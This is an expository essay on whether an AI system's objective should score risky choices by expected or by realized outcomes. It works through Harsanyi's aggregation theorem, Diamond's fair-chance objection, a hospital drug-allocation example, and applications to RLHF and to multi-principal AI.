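# Should AI objectives be judged on expected outcomes or on realized outcomes?

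## Two points at which a risky choice can be judged

An AI system that chooses on behalf of people needs an objective, a rule for scoring possible actions so that it can pick the best one. When an action has uncertain results and affects more than one person, the objective can score it in two ways. It can average each person's possible outcomes and score the distribution of those averages, or it can score every possible final distribution and then average the scores. Economists and philosophers debated this choice long before it arose in AI design. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that expected utility and unanimity lead to a weighted sum of people's utilities, and in 1967 Peter Diamond objected that a fair chance matters as well.

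### Ann, Bob and four prospects

Suppose a hospital's AI system must allocate a single course of a drug between two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal claim to it. Each option is a prospect, or lottery, which lists the possible final outcomes, their probabilities, and what each affected person gets in each outcome. A fair coin settles any uncertainty, and the numbers measure how well each patient fares.

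| Prospect | What the system does | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the whole course to Ann | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| B | Tosses the coin for the whole course | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |
| C | Divides the course by an untried method that works fully for both or for neither | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| D | Divides the course in the usual way, which helps each of them a little | Ann 1.5, Bob 1.5 | Ann 1.5, Bob 1.5 |

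Prospects A and B follow the pattern of Diamond's original example. Mongin and Pivato present that example in the same two-person form in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, with 1 in place of 4.

Language models have already faced something close to the choice between A and B. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models of the 2024–25 generation, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which of two eligible patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it at much the same rate across the scenarios, while the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models did, but still well below the human rate. After fine-tuning on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, four open models began to choose the coin, but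 more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the human had picked a patient.

Dickerson and colleagues treated the coin as a way to express indecision. Someone who chooses it may be stuck between the two patients or may think each deserves a chance, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. Only the second motive is a reason to rank B above A.

### What the numbers mean

Utility is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is for someone. Averaging the utilities in the table only makes sense if the distances between them are meaningful, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to obtain such numbers, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. We set Ann's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 4. To place an outcome in between, we offer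 her a gamble between the worst and the best, and adjust the chance of the best until she finds the gamble exactly as good as that outcome. If that happens at a chance of 3/8, the outcome has a utility of 3/8 × 4 = 1.5, which is Ann's utility in prospect D.

This method builds Ann's attitude to risk into the scale, so she is indifferent between a sure 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0. Her dislike of gambling is therefore no reason to favour the sure 2, because it has already helped determine which outcome counts as a 2.

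The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions, as they are for temperature. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change her preferences, so we can't compare her utilities with Bob's using only their preferences between gambles. Two people can rank every option identically, gambles included, even if one finds the best option wonderful and the worst unbearable while the other finds them all rather poor. To talk about equality between Ann and Bob, we also have to assume, as the table does, that 4 stands for the same level of well-being in both, and likewise 0 and 1.5.

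The expected utility of a prospect for one person is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ

For Ann, prospect B has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. This calculation uses probabilities that everyone here agrees on. Economists call this situation "risk", as in roulette, and use "uncertainty" for cases such as a horse race, where people must assign their own probabilities and may well disagree.

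Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason to rank prospects by an average rather than by the worst thing that could happen. They proved that someone whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, ranks prospects as if by expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks prospects this way satisfies all four axioms.

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
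- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Continuity.** If Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. No outcome is so terrible that the person would refuse even the tiniest chance of it for the sake of a gain. Many people say they would never stake their life for $10, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.
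- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Most of the later argument depends on the independence axiom. As Gustafsson states it in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, if the probability of Z is the same in both. Suppose Ann prefers surgery to tablets, then learns there is a 30% chance that the clinic will close and she will get neither. The closure would affect both plans equally, so it gives her no reason to switch to tablets.

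People often violate the independence axiom, even though it is hard to resist when put like that. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. But if both options are changed to pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, many people prefer the one with the $2,500 prize. The two options pay the same as each other on those tickets both before and after the change, so independence rules out this pair of choices. Some theorists defend the pair by counting regret as part of the outcome, since ending up with nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain $2,400. Others, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, replace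 the axiom with a weaker one.

Allais's case concerns one person's money. When an observer instead ranks prospects for Ann and Bob together, independence implies that an outcome in which Ann gets the drug and Bob does not must contribute the same value whether or not Bob had a chance of getting it. Diamond disputed this application of independence.

### Averaging first or weighing first

Ex ante evaluation works out each person's expected utility first, then judges the distribution of those expectations. Ex post evaluation judges the distribution of utility in each possible final outcome first, then averages those judgments by probability. Mongin and Pivato define the two egalitarian criteria by this order of steps. If W is whatever rule the judge uses to rate a distribution between Ann and Bob, and E stands for the probability-weighted average, then

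- ex ante value = W(E[u_Ann], E[u_Bob])
- ex post value = E[W(u_Ann, u_Bob)]

When W is a plain sum, the two judgments always agree, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) uses this fact, known as the linearity of expectation, to show that an allocation with the greatest total of expected utilities also has the greatest expected total utility. A designer whose objective adds up utilities can therefore average and sum in either order.

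A rule that responds to inequality has no such guarantee. One crude measure of inequality is the gap between the two patients. In prospect A, Ann expects 4 and Bob expects 0, so the gap between their expectations is 4, and it stays 4 however the coin lands. In prospect B, each expects 2, so there is no gap between their expectations. But heads leaves Ann 4 ahead and tails leaves Bob 4 ahead, so the gap is 4 in every final outcome and on average. B is therefore perfectly equal and A unequal when measured ex ante, but the two are equally unequal when measured ex post.

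Ann's lead over Bob is +4 on heads and −4 on tails. Averaging the leads first makes them cancel, so the gap is 0. The average gap is 4 if we instead measure its size for each outcome before averaging, because that removes the signs. Whether the leads should cancel is a moral question about whether Bob's chance of winning makes up, even in part, for his having nothing when he loses.

The same distinction arises in practical planning problems. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) considers where to place a facility when each person i bears a cost cᵢ and the planner cares about whoever bears the most. The planner can look at the largest expected cost, max E[cᵢ], or the expected largest cost, E[max cᵢ]. The first can be much lower than the second when someone is certain to bear a high cost but each person has only a small chance of being the one who does.

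Medicine accepts a prospect that resembles B. Participants in a randomised trial have the same chances of each treatment but then receive different ones. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes this as equal treatment ex ante without equal treatment ex post, and adds that medical ethics permits it only under "clinical equipoise", when nobody can tell beforehand which treatment is better. That condition weakens the precedent, because everyone knows beforehand that the loser of the toss in B gets nothing. The paper also cites a 1980 remark by the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz that shows disagreement outside medicine. They noted that some writers took ex ante welfare to be the natural standard, while others would call it "unacceptable and even, indeed, unconstitutional as a basis for taxation".

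### Three meanings of "realized"

To ask whether an objective should look at expected or at realized outcomes is to risk mixing up three separate questions.

A judge can assess a distribution at either of two stages, ex ante or ex post. Despite its name, ex post evaluation does not require waiting for the actual outcome. It considers every possible outcome and its probability, so the system can complete it before acting. Both methods use the same information.

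Another question is whether to judge a choice by how it happened to turn out. Judging in hindsight means considering only the outcome that occurred and ignoring the others that were possible. Suppose the system chose B and the coin came up heads. Ann has 4 and Bob has 0, just as they would have had under A, so a judge who sees only the result cannot tell a fair toss from favouritism. Or suppose the system chose C and the coin came up tails. Both patients have nothing and the choice looks dreadful, though the coin's result did not change how good the choice was when the system made it.

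Developers often build an AI system's objective from human judgments, so they have to decide what to show the people judging. In an outcome-level comparison, a person chooses between two finished results with no uncertainty shown, such as Ann treated and Bob not, or both slightly better. In a lottery-level comparison, the person sees the probabilities and chooses between two prospects, such as A and B. Someone who cares about fair chances can express that concern in a lottery-level comparison, but can do so in an outcome-level comparison only if the description of the result includes how it came about.

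How to evaluate prospects, whether to blame a system for bad luck, and what to show human judges are questions that can be answered independently. A hospital board might evaluate prospects ex post, refuse to blame a system for bad luck, and still want its human judges to see the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

Ex post evaluation, as defined above, averages over outcomes. In research on fair division, however, "ex post" often describes a guarantee that must hold in every possible outcome. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) distinguishes this stricter standard from "expected realized" fairness, which averages over outcomes and so allows a few bad ones. A very unlikely bad outcome breaks the guarantee but barely changes the average.

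### Learning an objective from comparisons

The usual way to turn human judgments into an objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of how developers now refine language models, alongside training on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores outcomes or behaviour, to many such choices. The standard version uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the scores r(x) and r(y) of two responses to the probability that a person prefers x:

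P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

If two options have equal scores, the probability of choosing x is one half. It rises to about 0.73 if x scores 1 higher than the other option, and to about 0.95 if x scores 3 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

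The developers then train the AI system to maximize expected reward, the average score of the responses it produces, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Maximizing this average means treating the scores as if they were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. But the differences between reward scores come from how consistently people pick one response over another, whereas Ann's utilities came from gambles that she found exactly as good as a sure outcome.

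## Harsanyi's argument that expected utility and unanimity lead to a weighted sum

An objective that adds up utilities gives the same answer whether the averaging or the adding comes first. Other objectives don't, so it matters whether there is a good reason to add. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) derives a weighted sum from assumptions about rational choice and unanimity, without assuming that utilities should be added.

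The theorem concerns a group of people and an evaluator who ranks prospects on behalf of them all. The evaluator could be a person, a hospital board or an AI system. There are three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the four expected-utility axioms.
- The evaluator's ranking satisfies them too.
- The evaluator respects ex ante Pareto: if one prospect has at least as high an expected utility as another for everyone, the evaluator ranks it at least as high, and if it is also higher for someone, the evaluator ranks it higher.

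Everyone, the evaluator included, uses the same probabilities. The conclusion, as Mongin and Pivato state it, is that there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every prospect p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility and W(p) is the evaluator's. A weaker version of the third premise requires only that the evaluator be indifferent whenever everyone else is. The formula still follows, but some weights may then be zero or negative.

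### A proof for two patients

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove the theorem using the example of fruit divided between two people, and the same steps work for Ann, Bob and the drug. Suppose V(x, y) is the evaluator's utility when Ann ends up with x and Bob with y. The zero of a utility scale is a convention, so we can set V(0, 0) = 0.

Start with prospects B (the coin toss for the whole course) and C (the untried method). Ann faces an even chance of 4 or 0 in each prospect, and so does Bob. Neither has any reason to prefer one to the other, so by ex ante Pareto the evaluator must find them equally good. Since the evaluator also ranks prospects by expected utility,

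½V(4, 4) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(4, 0) + ½V(0, 4)

and therefore V(4, 4) = V(4, 0) + V(0, 4). The number 4 plays no special part here. The same reasoning shows that V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y) for any x and y, so the value of an outcome splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

Next we need the size of each part. Ann finds a utility of 1.5 exactly as good as a 3/8 chance of 4, because that is how we constructed her scale. If Bob gets 0 either way, ex ante Pareto again makes the evaluator indifferent, so V(1.5, 0) = 3/8 × V(4, 0). In general, V(x, 0) = (x/4) × V(4, 0), and the same holds for Bob. Putting the parts together gives

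V(x, y) = a_Ann x + a_Bob y

where a_Ann = V(4, 0)/4 and a_Bob = V(0, 4)/4. Both weights are positive, since ex ante Pareto ranks treating one patient above treating neither.

Ex ante and ex post evaluation give the same result for a weighted sum, as they do for an unweighted one. Prospect B, for example, is worth 2a_Ann + 2a_Bob under both. An evaluator who accepts all three premises therefore never has to choose between the two methods. But with both weights equal to 1, prospects A, B and C all score 4 and D scores 3, so this evaluator is indifferent between tossing a coin for the drug and giving it to Ann.

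### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. If we measured Ann's utility from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 4, we would get the same rankings by giving her a tenth of her original weight. Requiring equal weights is therefore a substantive demand only if Ann's and Bob's scales are comparable.

Harsanyi had already published a separate argument, in 1953, that gives everyone equal weight. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of becoming each person affected, with that person's preferences, and ranks prospects on that basis. If the observer satisfies the expected-utility axioms, the observer ranks prospects by their average utility across these people. Someone equally likely to be Ann or Bob values prospect A at ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 and prospect D at 1.5, so prefers A.

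The philosopher John Rawls, who described a similar position behind a "veil of ignorance", rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility. He thought people in that position would pick the option whose worst place is best, which here is D. Mongin and Pivato also object that Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's preferences but presumably not all of them, and that once observers have set aside every preference of their own, it is unclear who is judging. The aggregation theorem avoids this problem because its evaluator doesn't have to imagine being anyone.

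Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's sum and add conditions that settle the weights. The evaluator may not favour anyone by name, and further conditions determine which alternatives are relevant to a comparison. Together, these conditions imply that the evaluator scales each person's utility so that their worst relevant outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, then adds up the scaled utilities. One pair of conditions makes only the available options relevant, while another includes every possible alternative.

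The choice matters a great deal in an example that Peitler and Schlag discuss. Option x gives four children 1,001 toys each and leaves a fifth to die of an illness. Option y gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If only x and y are relevant, the extra toy moves each of the four children from 0 to 1 on the utility scale, and x has the higher total, 4 to 1. If the scale also covers outcomes in which one of those four children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing and y has the higher total. Both rules satisfy Harsanyi's premises, so an evaluator can't conclude from the premises alone that the child should be saved.

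### Testing the premises

People's choices often violate the first premise, as in Allais's example. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk avoid this problem by following the philosopher John Broome, who reads the theorem as a claim about which prospects are better for people, whatever they choose. But "better for Ann" may not always be a complete ranking, because she may be unable to compare a small chance of full recovery with a certain modest improvement.

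Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, use a set of utility functions to represent a person who sometimes reserves judgment. The person ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Kurata and Nakamura also require that if nobody thinks one prospect is at least as good as another, the evaluator doesn't think so either. They prove that, however one function is picked for each person, the evaluator's set must include some weighted sum of the functions picked. The evaluator therefore still uses Harsanyi's weighted sums, but there may be many of them, and the evaluator must also reserve judgment when they rank two prospects differently.

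The second premise is more controversial, because it imposes independence on the evaluator, which is what Diamond disputed.

The first step of the proof depends on ex ante Pareto, which looks like the mildest of the three premises. The premise makes B and C equally good, although C always leaves the patients equal and B never does, so people who care about equality in final outcomes can reject it. It also covers everything people want, including what they want for each other. If Bob would rather Ann went without the drug, that wish is part of his utility. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) points out that the premise leads to a sum of these whole utilities, so a rule that counts only the self-regarding part of each person's utility can violate it.

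An evaluator who nearly satisfies ex ante Pareto has a utility function close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the evaluator never values a unanimously favoured prospect at more than ε below its rival, the evaluator's utility lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum. Suppose a hospital board slightly dislikes inequality. It scores "both treated" at 8 and "neither treated" at 0, but "only one treated" at 3 instead of 4. It then values C at 4 and B at 3, although Ann and Bob are indifferent, so it violates ex ante Pareto by 1. The nearest weighted sum is the patients' total minus 0.5, which gives 7.5 for both treated, −0.5 for neither and 3.5 for only one, each exactly 0.5 from the board's score. The bound gives no reason to respect unanimity to someone who rejects it on principle.

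### Whether the utilities measure well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that even if all three premises hold, the theorem isn't an argument for utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize total well-being. The numbers in Harsanyi's sum come from choices between gambles, and nothing in the premises connects them to how well people's lives go. If U represents Ann's ranking of prospects, so does U³, because it puts them in the same order. U is special only in that it lets us calculate a prospect's value as an average.

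Suppose three states of health give Ann a well-being of 0, 1 and 4 on some independent scale. She is so cautious that she finds the middle state exactly as good as an even chance of the best or the worst. If her utility is 0 for the worst state and 4 for the best, it is then 2 for the middle state. If the same is true of Bob, the sum of their utilities is the same when both are in the middle state (2 + 2) as when one is in the best and the other in the worst (4 + 0). But their total well-being is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. So an evaluator could satisfy every premise of Harsanyi's argument without adding up well-being.

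Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies by questioning the independent scale. Before the 1940s, utilitarians spoke of more and less well-being without settling how to measure the distances between levels. Greaves argues, tentatively, that the word therefore didn't refer to any one of several possible scales. On this view Harsanyi chose one way of making a vague term precise, rather than confusing utility with some other known quantity, and the dispute is only "a semantic storm in a teacup". The reply is strong against anyone who merely asserts that a separate scale exists, but it would be weaker against someone who could explain how to measure well-being without gambles and why the result counts as a measure of well-being.

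Mongin and Pivato accept that utilities might fail to measure well-being, but note that this doesn't show that they do fail, and that extra axioms can establish the link. They also point out that part of the result holds even if the objection is right. Whatever scales we use, the evaluator's ranking has the form f₁(U₁) + … + fₙ(Uₙ), where each f is increasing. A trade-off between Ann and Bob therefore doesn't depend on how well off anyone else is.

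A related problem is how to compare benefits to different people. As the philosopher Jake Nebel describes it, Broome's answer is that the theorem itself shows how to do this. On this view, judging that a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Bob is the same as judging that Ann's benefit is larger. This leaves no room to say that a smaller benefit matters more because its recipient is worse off.

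### When people disagree about the probabilities

Assuming shared probabilities is harmless when the risk is a coin toss. But people disagree about the probabilities of most real risks, and then Harsanyi's premises can contradict each other. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and neither cares what colour it is. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Their robot can either split the cake or give all of it to whoever is right about the colour.

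| Policy | If red | If green | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Ann 30, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Split | Ann 20, Bob 20 | Ann 20, Bob 20 | 20 | 20 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the bet, so ex ante Pareto favours it. But whatever the colour, the bet produces a total of 30 and the split produces a total of 40. An evaluator who gives Ann and Bob equal weight must then prefer the split by statewise dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every possible case.

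Ann and Bob agree on the bet only because they hold opposite beliefs, and they can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each of them an expected 15. Whatever the true probability, it gives at least one of them an expected 15 or less, while splitting would have given that person 20 for certain.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity" and proved in 1995 that it undermines the theorem in general. Suppose two people have different utilities but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. If they and the evaluator all maximize expected utility, and the evaluator respects ex ante Pareto, then the two people must have identical probabilities. Ann's part of the sum uses a probability of 0.9 for red and Bob's uses 0.1, but the evaluator needs a single probability. Mongin and Pivato report that the conflict remains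 even if only statewise dominance is required instead of full expected utility.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed respecting unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. That rules out the cake bet, but Mongin and Pivato give a counterexample with this structure. A treatment works in states 1 and 3, which each have a 49% probability, and fails in state 2, which has a 2% probability. Ann privately learns that state 3 is impossible, and Bob privately learns the same about state 1. Each is now 96% confident that the treatment will work. Because they agree on that probability, the treatment should go ahead under the restricted principle. But their combined information implies that the true state is 2, so the treatment is certain to fail.

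Allowing for vaguer beliefs doesn't help much either. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), Nakamura lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others, and lets the evaluator leave some prospects unranked. If each person cares about something the others are indifferent to, the evaluator must still give someone a weight of zero unless there is one set of probabilities that everybody finds most plausible. This happens even when people's most plausible beliefs differ only slightly.

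### The theorem in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers have used the theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out this argument before criticizing it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also applies the theorem to one person's competing interests, treating each interest as an "individual", and Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, links it to uncertainty between moral views.

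Critch and Russell accept the goal of respecting unanimity but show that fixed weights can't achieve it when beliefs differ. If the robot maximizes a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake, a low weight on Ann gives everything to Bob, an intermediate weight splits the cake, and a high weight gives everything to Ann, so no fixed weight produces the bet they both want.

They prove that to follow a Pareto-optimal policy, the system must multiply each person's initial weight by the probability that person assigned to what the system has since observed. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with weights of ½ and ½ and then sees a red cake, to which Ann assigned probability 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Ann's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Ann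 the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10, so Ann gets it all.

Critch and Russell hope such rules will make shared AI systems more attractive, so that rival nations build one together instead of racing to build their own. The rule suits the parties the theorem assumes, who know each other's beliefs, still disagree and choose to bet. It is harder to defend for patients in a hospital. After two independent observations, each nine times as likely under Ann's beliefs as under Bob's, her weight is 81 times his, even for decisions unrelated to what he got wrong.

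Alternatively, the system could apply one set of probabilities, perhaps its own, to everyone's utilities. *Consistent Aggregation* mentions this option and recommends bringing people's probabilities together where possible, because relying on their separate beliefs is wasteful when the system is better informed than they are. Harsanyi's weighted sum applies again once the probabilities are shared, but the system must sometimes refuse a bet that everyone wants.

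Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the weighted sum as a goal for AI. One of their criticisms is that the judgments developers collect are not the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, whereas developers typically ask raters whether a response is helpful or harmful. If most raters fail to notice some kind of discrimination, pooling their answers equally will build the same oversight into the system. They suggest giving more say to the people most exposed to a harm. They also cite a proof that the usual way of pooling many raters' comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many alternatives each voter ranks below it. A Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, so developers who train on pooled comparisons can't use Harsanyi's theorem to justify the result.

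They also criticize the aim of serving everyone at once. They argue that optimizing humanity's combined preferences would be computationally intractable, and that no developer able to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. They would prefer many AI systems, each following norms for its role that the people concerned have agreed on. These criticisms count against a single planner for the whole world, but hardly against a hospital AI choosing between two patients. Their doubt about whether we can compare benefits across people does apply to the hospital AI, which can't weigh Ann's recovery against Bob's without making that comparison.

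## Diamond's objection that a fair chance matters

Harsanyi's equally weighted sum gives the hospital's system no reason to toss a coin for the drug (prospect B) instead of giving the whole course to Ann (prospect A). In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's theorem, Peter Diamond argued that the coin toss matters because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

### The objection, premise by premise

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, restate Diamond's example with one indivisible good and two identical people. Applied to Ann and Bob, it involves three claims that can't all be true:

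- Ann and Bob have equal claims, so treating only Ann is exactly as good as treating only Bob.
- Replacing an outcome with an equally good one on one side of a coin doesn't change how good the prospect is. This follows from independence.
- Tossing the coin is better than giving the drug to Ann outright.

Prospect A leads to "only Ann treated" on both heads and tails. If we replace the tails outcome with "only Bob treated", A becomes B. The two outcomes are equally good, so by independence A and B are equally good, which contradicts the third claim. Diamond kept the third claim and rejected independence for an evaluator who chooses on behalf of others, because independence implies that only final results matter.

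The possible closure of Ann's clinic was irrelevant to her choice between surgery and tablets. The possibility of tails in B is different, because it is Bob's only chance of treatment. Someone who agrees with Diamond thinks this chance counts in B's favour even if the coin lands heads.

The preference for B is compatible with Harsanyi's other premises. Ann and Bob can both rank prospects by expected utility, and ex ante Pareto doesn't rank A against B, because A is better for Ann and B is better for Bob.

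Besides violating independence, the preference conflicts with statewise dominance, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) show in *Fairness and risk attitudes*. Their version of statewise dominance implies that two prospects are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible case. However the coin lands, one patient gets the drug and the other doesn't, so A and B must be equally good. An evaluator therefore can't accommodate Diamond by switching to a more cautious rule for social choices, such as Buchak's, because that rule also satisfies statewise dominance. Any other method that values each outcome without regard to its probability and then combines the values also fails to accommodate Diamond, whether or not it combines them by averaging.

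### What a preference for the coin can cost

So far, flipping the coin has not reduced the expected good. Now suppose that giving the drug directly to Ann would do slightly more good, perhaps because treatment can start at once, so her sure payoff rises from 4 to 4.2.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved A | Ann 4.2, Bob 0 | Ann 4.2, Bob 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
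| B | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the coin lands heads, improved A is better for Ann and no worse for Bob. If it lands tails, improved A gives 4.2 to Ann where B gives 4 to Bob. An impartial judge thinks 4 for Bob is as good as 4 for Ann, so 4.2 for Ann must be better. Improved A therefore has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, and by statewise dominance it is the better prospect. Yet an ex ante judge who cares enough about equality still prefers B, because its expectations of 2 for Ann and 2 for Bob are much more equal than improved A's 4.2 and 0.

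That judge knows before the toss that, whatever happens, the drug will do less good than it could have. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, construct a similar case with three people, where the choice is between giving a good to one of them and accepting a small loss to toss a coin between the other two. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, call dominance the minimal requirement of social rationality and regard violating it as the most serious fault of the ex ante approach.

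### Whether social choices need to satisfy the axioms

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that choices made for a whole society must meet the same standards of rationality as private ones. According to Epstein and Segal, he also argued that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Giving up 0.2 of a patient's recovery in order to toss a coin could be one such policy.

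Epstein and Segal answered by showing that an evaluator can drop independence and still rank prospects in an orderly way. They kept ex ante Pareto, and they kept completeness, transitivity and continuity for the evaluator. In place of independence they put two weaker conditions. Under "mixture symmetry", if two prospects are equally good, a lottery that gives them chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one that gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Under "randomization preference", if two prospects are equally good but somebody strictly prefers one and somebody else the other, then an even lottery between them is better than either. An evaluator satisfies all these conditions exactly when the value of a prospect is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, with a shape that rewards increases and evenness. One such function is

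W = U_Ann + U_Bob + ¼ × U_Ann × U_Bob

Prospect A scores 4 + 0 + 0 = 4, and B scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A biased coin that gives one patient a 1/3 chance and the other a 2/3 chance scores about 4.89, whichever patient it favours. Improved A scores 4.2, so B still scores higher, and would until Ann's sure payoff reached 5.

We can make the coin less valuable by shrinking the ¼. With 0.02 in its place, B scores 4.08 and loses to improved A. But as long as the number is above zero, some improvement in Ann's payoff will be too small to outweigh the coin, and the evaluator will violate statewise dominance. Epstein and Segal's theorem thus rebuts the charge that a preference for fair chances is arbitrary, but it doesn't remove this violation.

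### Counting the fair chance as part of the outcome

John Broome proposed a way to keep the axioms and still prefer the coin toss. If a fair chance matters, we should describe "Bob goes without the drug after losing a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Bob goes without the drug because the system gave it to Ann". Suppose losing fairly is worth 0.5 to Bob or Ann, and never having had a chance is worth 0. B then leads to a total of 4.5 however the coin lands, compared with 4 for A and 4.2 for improved A. An evaluator can therefore choose B while adding up utilities and respecting statewise dominance.

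The worry is that if we may add a detail to the outcomes whenever a ranking breaks an axiom, the axioms will never rule out any ranking. Someone who enjoyed watching coins spin could defend a preference for B in the same way. The obvious remedy is to admit only details that make a moral difference. Bradley and Stefánsson compare the fair toss to whether someone got something honestly, which most people would include in an outcome. But then we have to decide whether a fair chance makes a moral difference before we can apply the axioms, so the axioms can't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Diamond.

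The richer descriptions also create a problem for Harsanyi's proof, which assumes that any outcomes can be combined with any probabilities. For example, no prospect can lead with certainty to "Ann gets the drug and Bob loses a fair toss", because if that result were certain, the toss would not have been fair.

In practice, a designer also needs to know how much a fair chance is worth, and the figure of 0.5 above was made up. Fleurbaey and colleagues complain that Broome's theory and a related one by the economist Peter Hammond are "too abstract and implicit" to apply. They tried to make the idea explicit by letting the value of a person's final situation depend on what might have happened to that person instead. Statewise dominance then becomes much less restrictive. Even so, they found that anyone who combines rationality with separability, which allows a judge to ignore people whom a decision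 doesn't affect, must still choose between giving priority to the worst off and respecting people's own attitudes to risk.

The economist Edi Karni treats the value of a fair procedure as part of people's own preferences. In *Social welfare functions and fairness* (Karni, 1996), an outcome includes the procedure that led to it, and two procedures can differ even if they give everyone the same chances. A mother with one ticket to Disney World can toss a coin in front of her two children, or toss it in another room and announce who gets the ticket. Each child has an even chance either way, but after the hidden toss the children see only an arbitrary decision. Similarly, if a hospital system drew a random number without telling patients, they would see only an arbitrary decision.

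In Karni's example, a person's utility is the square root of their chance of getting the good. Tossing a fair coin between two people then gives each a utility of about 0.71, or 1.41 in total, while giving the good to one of them outright gives a total of 1. The coin toss therefore ranks higher on Harsanyi's sum of utilities, without any special rule about fairness.

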